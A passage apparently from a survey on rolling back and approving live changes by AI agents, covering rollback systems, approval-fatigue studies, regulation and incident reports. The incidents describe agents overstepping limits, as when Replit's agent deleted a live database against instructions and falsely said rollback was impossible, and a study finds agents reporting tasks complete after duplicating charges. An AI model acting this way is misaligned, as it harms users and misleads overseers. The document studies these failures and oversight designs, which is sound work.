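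Compensation should also go back no further than necessary. Suppose an agent has written a guest list, booked a hall for 50 people and sent the invitations, and the user then asks for room for 80. The agent should go back to just before it booked the hall. Going back to the beginning would waste the guest list, and undoing only the invitations would leave a hall that is too small. Zhai and colleagues proved that going back to just before the earliest conflicting action takes the least work, provided that going back further never reduces the work of compensation.

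In 1,008 test runs, agents that followed this rule did about as well as agents that started again, and discarded 14.6 times fewer steps. The tools were simulated and each was labeled with its class, so the tests don't cover failed cancellations or misclassified actions.

### STRATUS: undoing a repair that makes things worse

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs cloud services without asking a person. One agent detects failures, another finds their cause, a third makes repairs and a fourth undoes them. Only the repair and undo agents can change the service, and they never work at the same time.

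STRATUS groups repair commands into transactions, each of which it either keeps or undoes as a whole. A transaction has at most 20 commands. Before it begins, STRATUS records the state of the service and calculates a severity:

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service guarantees + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are positive numbers, and the severity is infinite if the whole system is down. After the last command, STRATUS calculates the severity again. It keeps the repair if the number has stayed the same or fallen, and otherwise restores the recorded state. Chen, Pan and colleagues illustrate the rule with examples like these:

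| Repair | Severity before, during and after the commands | Decision | Final severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a faulty machine | 12, 18, 9 | Keep | 9 |
| Install a corrected version | 15, 22, 11 | Keep | 11 |
| Install a version that turns out to be faulty | 15, 24, 30 | Undo | 15 |

STRATUS saves the state of each resource before changing it, so it can undo its changes by restoring these states in reverse order. It refuses commands it can't undo, or replaces them with safer ones, for example by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

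The severity at the end of a transaction is therefore never higher than it was when STRATUS first found the failure. The proof assumes that every undo restores the state exactly and that no other agent changes the service in the meantime. The first assumption is difficult to meet in practice. Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that restoring a recorded state may not be enough for an application's own data and its interactions with outside systems.

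The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during a transaction. In the last example, the severity doubles before STRATUS undoes the repair, and users would notice. Because severity counts only problems that monitoring detects, a repair that silently damaged customers' records could pass.

On AIOpsLab and ITBench, two sets of cloud repair tasks, STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many failures as the best earlier agents. Chen, Pan and colleagues credit much of this to the agent's ability to try a repair, undo it and try another. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3, which are far weaker than current models, so the success rates are out of date.

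Neither benchmark includes real customers, and a success rate doesn't measure the disruption that failed attempts cause. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, found that the evidence for practices such as undoing agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

### Cordon: holding changes back until the task ends

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps most changes from taking effect until the agent has finished. The agent edits a shadow copy of its files that only it can see, while emails and other outgoing requests wait in an outbox. At the end, Cordon checks the edits and requests together. It then either applies the edits to the real files and sends the requests, or discards both.

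Checking the whole task can reveal problems that checking each step separately would miss. In one test, a cleanup command deleted many files from a folder. The agent was allowed to change that folder, but the total number of deletions exceeded a limit, so Cordon discarded the deletions before they affected any real files.

To measure rollback, Chen, Dong and colleagues wrote five scripts in which an agent's step damages its workspace. They undid the damage with Cordon or with standard Git commands, counted the remaining differences, and checked whether the work could continue:

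| Method | Median time to undo | Median number of leftover differences | Trials in which work could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset, then clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git restores only the files it tracks, so the restore and reset commands left behind new files that the agent had created. The clean command removed these files, but Git didn't restore some changed file permissions. Cordon took 179 milliseconds for the failed step, the undo and the check together, compared with 100 to 111 for Git. It does more work in advance so that the undo itself is quick.

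The scripts used only local files and no language model, so they didn't test whether an agent would notice that it needed to undo something, or whether anyone could recover from a message that Cordon had already released. Chen, Dong and colleagues say that Cordon can't take back such a message.

Holding changes back is also less suited to tasks where the agent needs to see a change's real effects. An agent can prepare a fix in a shadow copy, but it can't learn whether the fix ends an outage until the live service is running it. It also can't get a reply to an email that hasn't been sent. To repair a live service, an operator could use Cordon's method while the agent prepares the change and a rule like STRATUS's once the change is live.

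### AgentRewind: restoring the agent together with its files

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return to an earlier point in its task. Before each decision the model makes, the system saves the conversation and the files in the workspace. If the agent gets stuck, it chooses one of these checkpoints and writes a note about what it has learned. The system then restores that checkpoint and adds the note.

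In one task, the agent had to repair a library that reads astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files. Six of the files were deliberately damaged and had to stay that way because the tests used them. After repairing the library, the agent ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote all six with valid images.

An agent that could only continue recreated the damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. One that had to start again recovered the originals but lost its repairs, and it failed in 26 attempts. The agent with AgentRewind went back to just before it ran the catalogue program, kept its repairs, and finished the task with the right setting.

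Zhuang and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter, using GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks:

| What the system restores | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the agent carries on | 62.2% |
| Conversation and files, with the agent's note | 87.8% |
| Files only, with the note | 65.9% |
| Conversation and files, without the note | 51.2% |
| Conversation only, with the note | 43.9% |

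Restoring the agent's conversation but not its files was much worse than not rolling back at all. The agent then had no memory of the mistake that its files still reflected.

A note that an agent keeps through a rollback has to separate lessons from claims about the present. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, point out that restoring an earlier state makes some of what the agent learned false. For example, the tests still need a running database after a rollback, but the database may no longer be running. The paper's system keeps facts about how the environment behaves and a history of earlier attempts, but leaves out claims about the environment's current state. It raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points.

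The 82 tasks give agents more help than a live service would, because the benchmark describes the first unmet requirement after each failed attempt. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 the improvement was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. Neither benchmark covers effects on other systems, and AgentRewind restores nothing outside the workspace folder.

### Repeating an action after a restore

The opposite mismatch arises when a harness restores an agent's memory to a point before the agent did something that still has effects outside the machine. The agent doesn't remember the action and may repeat it, like the one that could have bought a second laptop for a school. In a small experiment in *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent repeated a completed action in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one.

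*Resume Means Resume* (2026) reports that three major agent frameworks document three incompatible rules for resuming a task, and that two of the frameworks break their own rules. Developers therefore can't rely on a framework's ability to save and restore checkpoints for any assurance about actions the agent has already completed.

An agent can also repeat an action when nothing has been restored, if it never learns whether the first attempt worked. Suppose it asks a payment service to charge a customer and receives no reply. The request may have been lost, or the charge may have gone through and the reply was lost. The agent can tell these cases apart by checking for the charge. But if the request is only delayed, the agent finds no charge and sends another request, and the customer pays twice.

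Li proved that checking cannsolve this problem if the delay has no known limit. An agent that always completes the task when a request is lost must eventually resend it. Until then, a lost request looks the same as a delayed one, so the agent will also resend a request that is only delayed.

The solution is an idempotency key, an identifier that the agent attaches to a request and reuses if it has to repeat it. The service carries out only one request with each key. Li tested nine models in 25,930 simulated episodes, most of which included a fault such as a lost reply:

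| Situation | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The reply is lost, and the agent can check the result | 0.5% |
| The request is delayed | 56% |
| The network delivers the request twice | 74% |

These figures are for the strongest models, which had instructions to do everything exactly once. When Li changed the services so that every request could carry a key, the overall share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases, the agent had left the key off its first request or changed it for the second. Because Li introduced the faults on purpose, the percentages don't indicate how often duplicates occur in ordinary work.

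A restored agent may not remember which key it used, so the harness should create the keys and store them where a restore can't erase them. An operator also can't rely on the agent to report a duplicate, since in 90% of the episodes with one, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### Checks that are out of date when the change is made

An agent may check that a change is safe and then spend a minute planning, during which someone else changes the system. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested guards that run at the moment the agent's change reaches a database. In one example, an agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and decides to make it the official copy. Something then changes before the agent's request arrives:

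| What changes | Guard that blocks if anything in the database has changed | Guard that blocks if this record has changed | Guard that rechecks the safety conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Someone adds an audit entry to its record | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Someone adds a note elsewhere | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

In the second and third rows the agent's information is out of date, but the change is still safe.

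Zheng, Long and colleagues tried sixteen such operations on a real database. Without a guard, 45.5% of 3,520 changes were unsafe. Each of the three guards stopped every unsafe change. When the intervening change was harmless, the database-wide guard still blocked the agent every time and the record guard blocked it 80% of the time, while the guard that rechecked the conditions never blocked it. The researchers chose the mix of harmless and harmful changes, so the rates could be quite different in a live service.

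Rechecking the conditions works only if someone has listed all of them. Five further tests involved conditions missing from the list, such as an approval that had since expired. The guard that rechecked conditions allowed the unsafe change in every trial. The record guard blocked the change in three of the five tests, because the record had been altered in those three. An operator could therefore use the record guard for actions that are hard to undo, where a mistake is worse than an unnecessary delay, and recheck only the conditions for other actions.

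The check and the change also have to happen in one step. When the researchers deliberately altered the record between the two, checking first was no better than not checking. With more natural timing, at most 0.2% of changes were unsafe, because the gap between the check and the change was very short. That rate may be acceptable for changing a routine setting but not for deleting data.

The message an agent receives after an unsafe change is blocked also affects whether it tries again. Agents retried the change 48.2% of the time when the message reported only that the record had changed and included a copy that might be out of date, but 1.6% of the time when it named the failed condition and gave its current value. These tests used small open models, and stronger ones may be less likely to retry.

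An undo needs the same protection, because it is also a change based on earlier information. Waghmare and Sufi used a command that restored a database row's old value only if the row still contained the value the agent had written. If someone had changed the row since, the command left the newer value in place.

### The rarest ability

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep memories and other records from one task to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 27 offered any form of rollback.

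Even those 27 include systems that only restore a stored fact or compensate for a half-finished task. Fewer still reverse an effect outside the system, such as a payment, though this kind of rollback matters most to other people because correcting an agent's memory doesn't return their money. The survey counts research rather than products and isn't presented as a complete census.

Ding and colleagues attribute the shortage to what agents fail to record when they act. To reverse a payment, someone needs its reference number and a link to the information that led the agent to make it. If that information turns out to be wrong, the link also shows which other payments to check. Most of the systems in the survey keep no such record, so their operators would have to search for the affected payments by hand.

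## Who must approve a change, and what the approval is worth

Agents can rarely reverse what they have done to other people, so anyone entitled to refuse a change needs the chance to do so beforehand. This is simple when a developer's agent patches the developer's own program, but harder when one company owns the software, another supplies the agent, and thousands of people use it.

### Four parties

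Suppose a web shop uses a support agent that a separate company operates. The shop's hosting provider runs a maintenance agent, which wants to replace the tool that the support agent uses to issue refunds. One way to divide the decisions is by who would bear the consequences:

| Party | What it can agree to | What it can't decide for others |
|---|---|---|
| The shop, which owns the refund software | New code, and the risk to its own data and income | How the support agent works for other shops |
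| The company that operates the support agent | Changes to that agent's tools, instructions and permissions | The shop's refund policy |
| The hosting provider, which answers for the maintenance agent | Letting its agent make this kind of change, and paying for any damage | Changes to software it doesn't own |
| The shop's customers | New uses of their personal data | How the shop writes its code |

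The shop can't ask every customer about every fix, and if all of them had to agree, one refusal would block a repair that the others need. For most changes, it can only rely on the terms its customers have accepted and warn them about interruptions. A tool that sent their purchase history to another company would need more than accepted terms and a warning.

One person often fills several of these roles. A developer who runs a coding agent on a personal project owns the software and answers for the agent, so one approval is enough. Problems start when an agent treats one party's consent as everyone's. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. The user had consented only to cancelling their own job, and the one the agent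 picked could have belonged to a colleague.

An agent can also give another agent work that the user never approved. The second agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be, so everything in them looks authorized. Anthropic therefore checks a task when one agent hands it over, while the software can still compare it with the user's request. If the support agent asked for a new refund tool, its request would not show that the shop wanted one.

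### The consent of the changed agent

None of the gates described so far requires permission from the agent being changed. In L3M, agents can propose improvements to the shared instructions they follow, but only a human can publish them.

The main argument against giving the agent a veto comes from *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues. An agent that pursues a goal has a reason to resist any change to that goal, because after the change it would no longer pursue the original one. With a veto, a faulty agent could protect the fault its operator wanted to correct.

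The argument for asking the agent depends on whether AI systems have interests. If they do, changing an agent's memory or character might harm it. Anthropic says in the constitution for its Claude models that it will seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect Claude. It also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, so Claude is consulted but has no veto. The constitution is much more about the model itself than about the tools or rules in a harness.

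Asking the support agent also has a practical benefit. The agent may have promised a customer a refund that it has not yet issued, which the hosting provider's monitoring might not show. Its answer would help determine when to make the switch, even if it has no right to refuse.

### Why approval must attach to exact content

Suppose the shop's owner reads the new refund tool and approves it. The agent then notices a failing test, edits one line, and installs the result. If the gate recorded only "refund tool: approved", it can't detect that the owner never saw the installed version.

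A gate can prevent this with a content hash, a short string calculated from every byte of a file. Changing a single character changes the hash, and with a modern hash function nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The gate stores the hash of the version the owner read, hashes the file again just before installation, and blocks the installation if the two hashes differ.

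Approving a command is much weaker than approving the files it uses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code `setup.py` contains at that moment.

A user's permission for a tool can stay in force after the tool's code changes. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that this could happen in all seven agent frameworks it examined, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. A user could therefore grant permission to a harmless tool, and that permission could still apply after a harmful update. Asking the user before each use did not solve the problem, because the user was approving the use of the tool and not its current code. The tools that the researchers altered also kept doing their ordinary jobs, so a correct result did not show that the update was safe.

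Kan and colleagues conclude that an approval should apply to the specific code someone reviewed and the packages it depends on, and should lapse when any of these change.

L3M applies this rule to Makefiles, which list the commands for building a program. Anyone who can edit a Makefile can decide what the next build will run. An agent in L3M may edit one, but only a human can approve it, a step Eisenach and colleagues call blessing. The blessing command hashes the Makefile, the files it includes by name, and the scripts its commands call, then stores the result where no agent can write. If any of these files changes, later builds won't run until a human blesses the Makefile again. The model also can't add its own arguments to a build.

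The design is adapted from a computer security rule that no region of memory should be both writable and executable. Here, the agent that writes a file can't run it until someone else has approved those exact bytes.

For a live update, the hash should also cover the state transformer. Otherwise, an owner could approve harmless code and get an unexpected conversion of the data. The approval should name the system to be changed, because an update that is safe on a test server can be dangerous in production. It should also expire after a set time, because reorganising the database can make a previously safe update dangerous.

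A matching hash shows that the code is unchanged but not what it does, and a tool's legitimate maintainer can publish a harmful version with a valid signature. Kan and colleagues therefore also recommend limiting what each tool can do while it runs, as L3M does with capability tokens.

Strict hashing also delays good updates until someone approves them. A company with fifty tools that each change once a week would have to read fifty updates a week, and the evidence on repeated requests suggests that few would get much attention.

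### How often people say yes

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. A high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because a careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

A better test is whether people notice a request they should refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts.

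The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so their own code wasn't at risk. An engineer protecting a live service might well be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic alternative to these prompts. But the low stakes don't explain why testers did worse as the session went on, because the stakes didn't change.

Reviews of finished code show a similar trend, though the cause is less clear. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' proposed changes to open-source projects during 2025. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%. Over the same months, the approval rate for changes written by people in those projects fell, so the reviewers had not just become more lenient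 in general.

Yu and colleagues think that reviewers had become used to approving agents' work, but acknowledge that they did not measure the code's quality. If the agents had improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more and comment less. The study is good evidence that reviewers wrote less about each change, but weak evidence that they missed more mistakes.

Someone who reads code carefully may still pay little attention to what an agent does while producing it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This matters for live systems because a command can delete a database without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with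 agents approved actions this way more often than those who did not, so awareness of the danger may not be enough.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of problems with AI agents, 105 of which involved a weakness in the user's review. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt lacked the information the user needed to make a sensible decision.

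### Do fewer prompts restore meaning?

Constant prompts can make approval meaningless, even when the owner behaves reasonably. When hundreds of requests arrive and almost all are harmless, reading each one closely takes far more time than it seems to save. The owner learns to click "yes", and then does so for the request that should have been refused. The log records that the owner approved a change they never considered.

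Shortcuts can make this worse. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that an "always allow" button reduces fatigue but quietly widens what the agent may do. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A system that learns from past approvals has the same weakness. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference.

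Defenders of human approval reply that people would take prompts seriously if there were fewer of them and each concerned something important. Claude Code's figures give this some support, since users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but 3% of its individual requests. Plans arrive less often and describe a whole piece of work. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% shows that they are paying attention, not necessarily that they are spotting danger.

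Cutting the number of prompts doesn't help by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action separately. Another first set separate rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

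The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group that used them blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent acted. They then approved most of the agent's requests. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through under the rules, participants had approved 133 when prompted. The two designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which feature caused the worse result. It also provides little evidence about fatigue over a working day, since even 18 prompts is a small number.

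The content of an approval prompt seems to matter more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file called `report.csv` and asks to send that file to the auditor. The request shows the correct recipient and an unremarkable file name, but not the earlier copying step that makes sending the file a breach of the user's instruction.

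The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request:

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
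| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The designs in the last two rows present the same facts, and the difference between them could be due to chance. After adjustment it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. People using the best design still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions and took twice as long as those who saw only a short description.

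The reply is therefore partly right. A request to change a live service should describe the effect on that service: which sessions will end, which records the state transformer will rewrite, and which effects cannot be undone. But a good request only improves the odds that someone notices a bad change. Hossain and colleagues also tested a monitor that traces where an agent's data came from. When the monitor could block actions by itself, it cut the share of attempts with an unsafe effect from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. If software can check a condition reliably, asking a person to check it instead mostly adds to the number of prompts people have to review.

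The timing of the request matters too. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most agents let users inspect only the final result. Salerno and colleagues report that the 48 participants in that research preferred to confirm steps along the way. In a live service, a check at the end comes after the change has already affected customers.

### Separating the proposer from the approver

If people can review only a few requests well, something else has to decide which ones reach them. L3M does this with a second model, which reviews any action that the harness can't undo and that no capability token has limited in advance. The exchange has four steps:

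1. The reviewing model, which has no tools of its own, reads the proposed action and the agent's reason for it. It judges the action safe or risky and may suggest a safer way to do the same work.
2. The agent receives the verdict. It can go ahead with an action judged safe, switch to another method, or withdraw.
3. If the agent wants to go ahead with an action judged risky, it sends a defence, and the reviewer judges again.
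4. If they still disagree, a human sees the action, the agent's reason and the reviewer's verdict, and decides. When nobody is present, the default answer is no.

Eisenach and colleagues measured how often reviews of shell commands would need a human in their benchmark tests. Only 2.4% of the reviewed commands ended in a stalemate that a human would have had to settle. The agent switched to a safer tool in about 6% of cases and withdrew in another 2%. The median review took 8.6 seconds, and reviews raised the number of model calls per attempt by roughly 85%.

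A low stalemate rate is reassuring only if the reviewer is right when it agrees. When its first verdict was "risky", about nine in ten second rounds ended with "safe". The agent may have supplied a fact that the reviewer was missing, or it may have persuaded the reviewer without one, and the figures don't show which. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's stated reason can leave out important information, such as where a value came from. They treat the review as an extra defence and rely on the tokens to set the real limits.

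In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a separate model approves or blocks actions. This reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system prompts the user. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a comparable feature in OpenAI's Codex, Auto-review, which passes final approval to a separate reviewer agent.

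In the study with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. An earlier version did less well on harder cases. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" wants a tidier code change and has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

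Any automatic reviewer can compare a change with what the owner has said, but it can't supply consent the owner never gave. For the shop's refund tool, a second model could reasonably judge whether the new code matches the shop's written instructions. If the shop has given none, the hosting provider can conclude from the model's approval only that the change looks harmless.

Operations agents mostly use a setting to separate proposing a change from making it. Microsoft's Azure agent and Replit's monitoring agent can each wait for a person to approve a repair. With the automatic setting, no second party reviews the particular change. Anthropic reports favourable results for auto mode but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The failure of Amazon's two-person approval rule showed that the software has to enforce the separation between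 proposing a change and making it.

Recording who did what also helps. Gertler and colleagues propose logging every important change to a harness, including the old and new values, who or what requested it, who authorized it, how long it was in force, and whether anyone reversed it. The agent must not be able to edit these entries. An owner could then find every change that its proposer also approved.

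### Cars: rules for every update

Regulators already had to decide how manufacturers may change cars and medical devices after selling them. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates to vehicles in the countries that apply it, including the members of the European Union and Japan. The manufacturer needs an approved system for managing updates. For updates sent over the air, the regulation sets requirements for each stage:

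- **Before the update.** The manufacturer must be able to tell the user what the update is for, what it changes, how long it will take, and which functions will be unavailable in the meantime.
- **During the update.** The vehicle must have enough power to finish and, if necessary, to recover. If updating while driving could be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle until the update is over.
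- **If the update fails.** The vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.
- **After the update.** The user must be able to find out whether it succeeded and what has changed.

This comes closest to the conditions for a live update, because it covers when the switch happens as well as the new code. A parked car is much like a server at the top of its loop, since neither is in the middle of a task. An operations agent could similarly confirm, before starting a repair, that it has enough time and disk space to undo it.

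The regulation requires the manufacturer to inform users about an update but doesn't require their consent. Its recovery rule covers only updates that fail or stop partway, so an update that installs correctly but makes the brakes worse would fall under other safety rules.

### Medical devices: a plan approved in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one.

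In December 2024, the FDA published final guidance on predetermined change control plans for devices that use AI. A plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and install them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner, as long as its accuracy on a set test stays above a stated level. The plan could not cover changing the software to diagnose a different disease, because the device must stay within its intended use.

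An approved plan is consent to a class of changes, like a Replit customer's decision to publish fixes automatically, but it is far more specific. In a simple plan, the owner of a web service could allow the agent to restart it up to twice an hour if no database conversion is running and the last backup succeeded. The gate could check each condition without asking anyone, which would remove many routine prompts and leave the owner more time for unusual requests.

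A plan approved in advance covers only the changes someone foresaw. An agent is often most useful when it finds a repair that nobody had thought of, and that repair would need fresh approval.

### The EU AI Act: when a change makes a new system

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest product rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

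Under the AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after its release don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined and documented them in advance. This resembles the FDA's plan, but many providers under the Act carry out the assessment themselves, whereas the FDA has to authorize a plan before the manufacturer can use it.

Under the Act, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system also takes on the provider's legal duties if the system remains high-risk. If an employer's maintenance agent rewrote the harness of a recruitment system the employer had bought, the employer could become responsible for the whole system. The web shop's refund tool would probably not be high-risk, so these rules would not apply to it.

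The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to begin mainly in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

This approach does not easily cover an agent that changes its own harness. Gertler and colleagues note that the Act requires high-risk systems to have automatic logs and technical documentation that covers predetermined changes. They find no law that provides a common way to apply these duties when the harness changes independently of the model. Small changes can add up, as they do in test scores, so a provider could set a limit in advance on the total change since the version it assessed.

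## Incident reports of live changes by AI agents and other automation

Several failures since 2024, some involving AI agents and others ordinary automation, show what can happen to users when approval or another guarantee is missing. Comparing them helps separate the risks that agents add from the risks operators already faced.

### Kiro and a deleted environment

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let an AI coding agent called Kiro change the live system that ran Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending. According to the Financial Times, which cited four people familiar with the matter, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the service interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* gives both the newspaper's account and Amazon's.

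AWS would normally have required a second person to approve the change, but Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and that engineer could make the change without approval.

Amazon has not explained how its engineers restored the service or why it took so long. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, describes the change as a teardown and replacement through CloudFormation, an AWS tool that builds environments from a template. A template can rebuild the machines and settings, but not necessarily the data they held. AWS later required peer review for production access. The Stack noted that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule applies to access by agents.

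Amazon disputes the cause. It blames user error, a misconfigured role that gave the engineer broader permissions than expected, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The Financial Times also reported a second AWS outage, which it linked to another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim of a second outage "entirely false". It had earlier said that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", so the two sides may partly disagree about what counts as an AWS outage.

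Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, whatever tool the engineer used. But the broad permissions don't explain why Kiro used them to delete a live environment. An operator would need to address both the permissions and the agent's behavior.

### Amazon's shop in March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. In the worst incident, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* (Canadian Occupational Safety) cites reported losses of 120,000 orders on March 2 and 6.3 million on March 5.

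Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool. The tool gave inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and an engineer followed it. Amazon hasn't said which incident this was, so nobody outside the company can tell how many lost orders were due to AI.

In that incident, a person made the change, so the consent guarantee was formally met. But verification was missing because nobody checked the advice against the current system. Amazon also acknowledges that its systems let the mistake affect more than it should have.

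Amazon has published little about how it recovered. According to internal documents, its next step was a 90-day period in which engineers changing about 335 of the most important retail systems would need extra approvals and documentation, and their changes would have to pass automated reliability checks. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, called these measures "controlled friction".

The main dispute is over how much AI contributed to the outages. An internal Amazon document prepared for a meeting about them listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that reports of new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools are false.

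These statements conflict less than they seem to. "AI-assisted changes" is a wider category than "AI-written code", and the document covered several months while Amazon's reply covered one week. The extra approvals could also apply to every change to an important system, whether or not AI was involved. The deletion could have been a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment.

Amazon's claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept because, by the company's own account, the engineer acted on wrong advice from an AI tool. That advice led to the initial damage, and the missing limit allowed it to spread.

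### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

Lemkin had said in advance that he did not consent, but nothing in the software stopped the agent from running the command. The agent's development work also used the same database as the live app.

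The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

Replit didn't contest that the deletion happened, but its cause is less certain. The agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked", which is poor evidence of the cause because a model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of what led to its action.

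Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes a similar loss. Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website, and a setup mistake on his new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which resources were live. It erased the site's network, services and database, including years of course data, when it should only have removed duplicates.

Grigorev had let the agent both plan and carry out the changes, and he later wrote that this had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. He recovered the data with help from AWS support. He blames his own reliance on the agent as well as the setup mistake, and nobody appears to dispute his account.

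### CrowdStrike's twenty-first value

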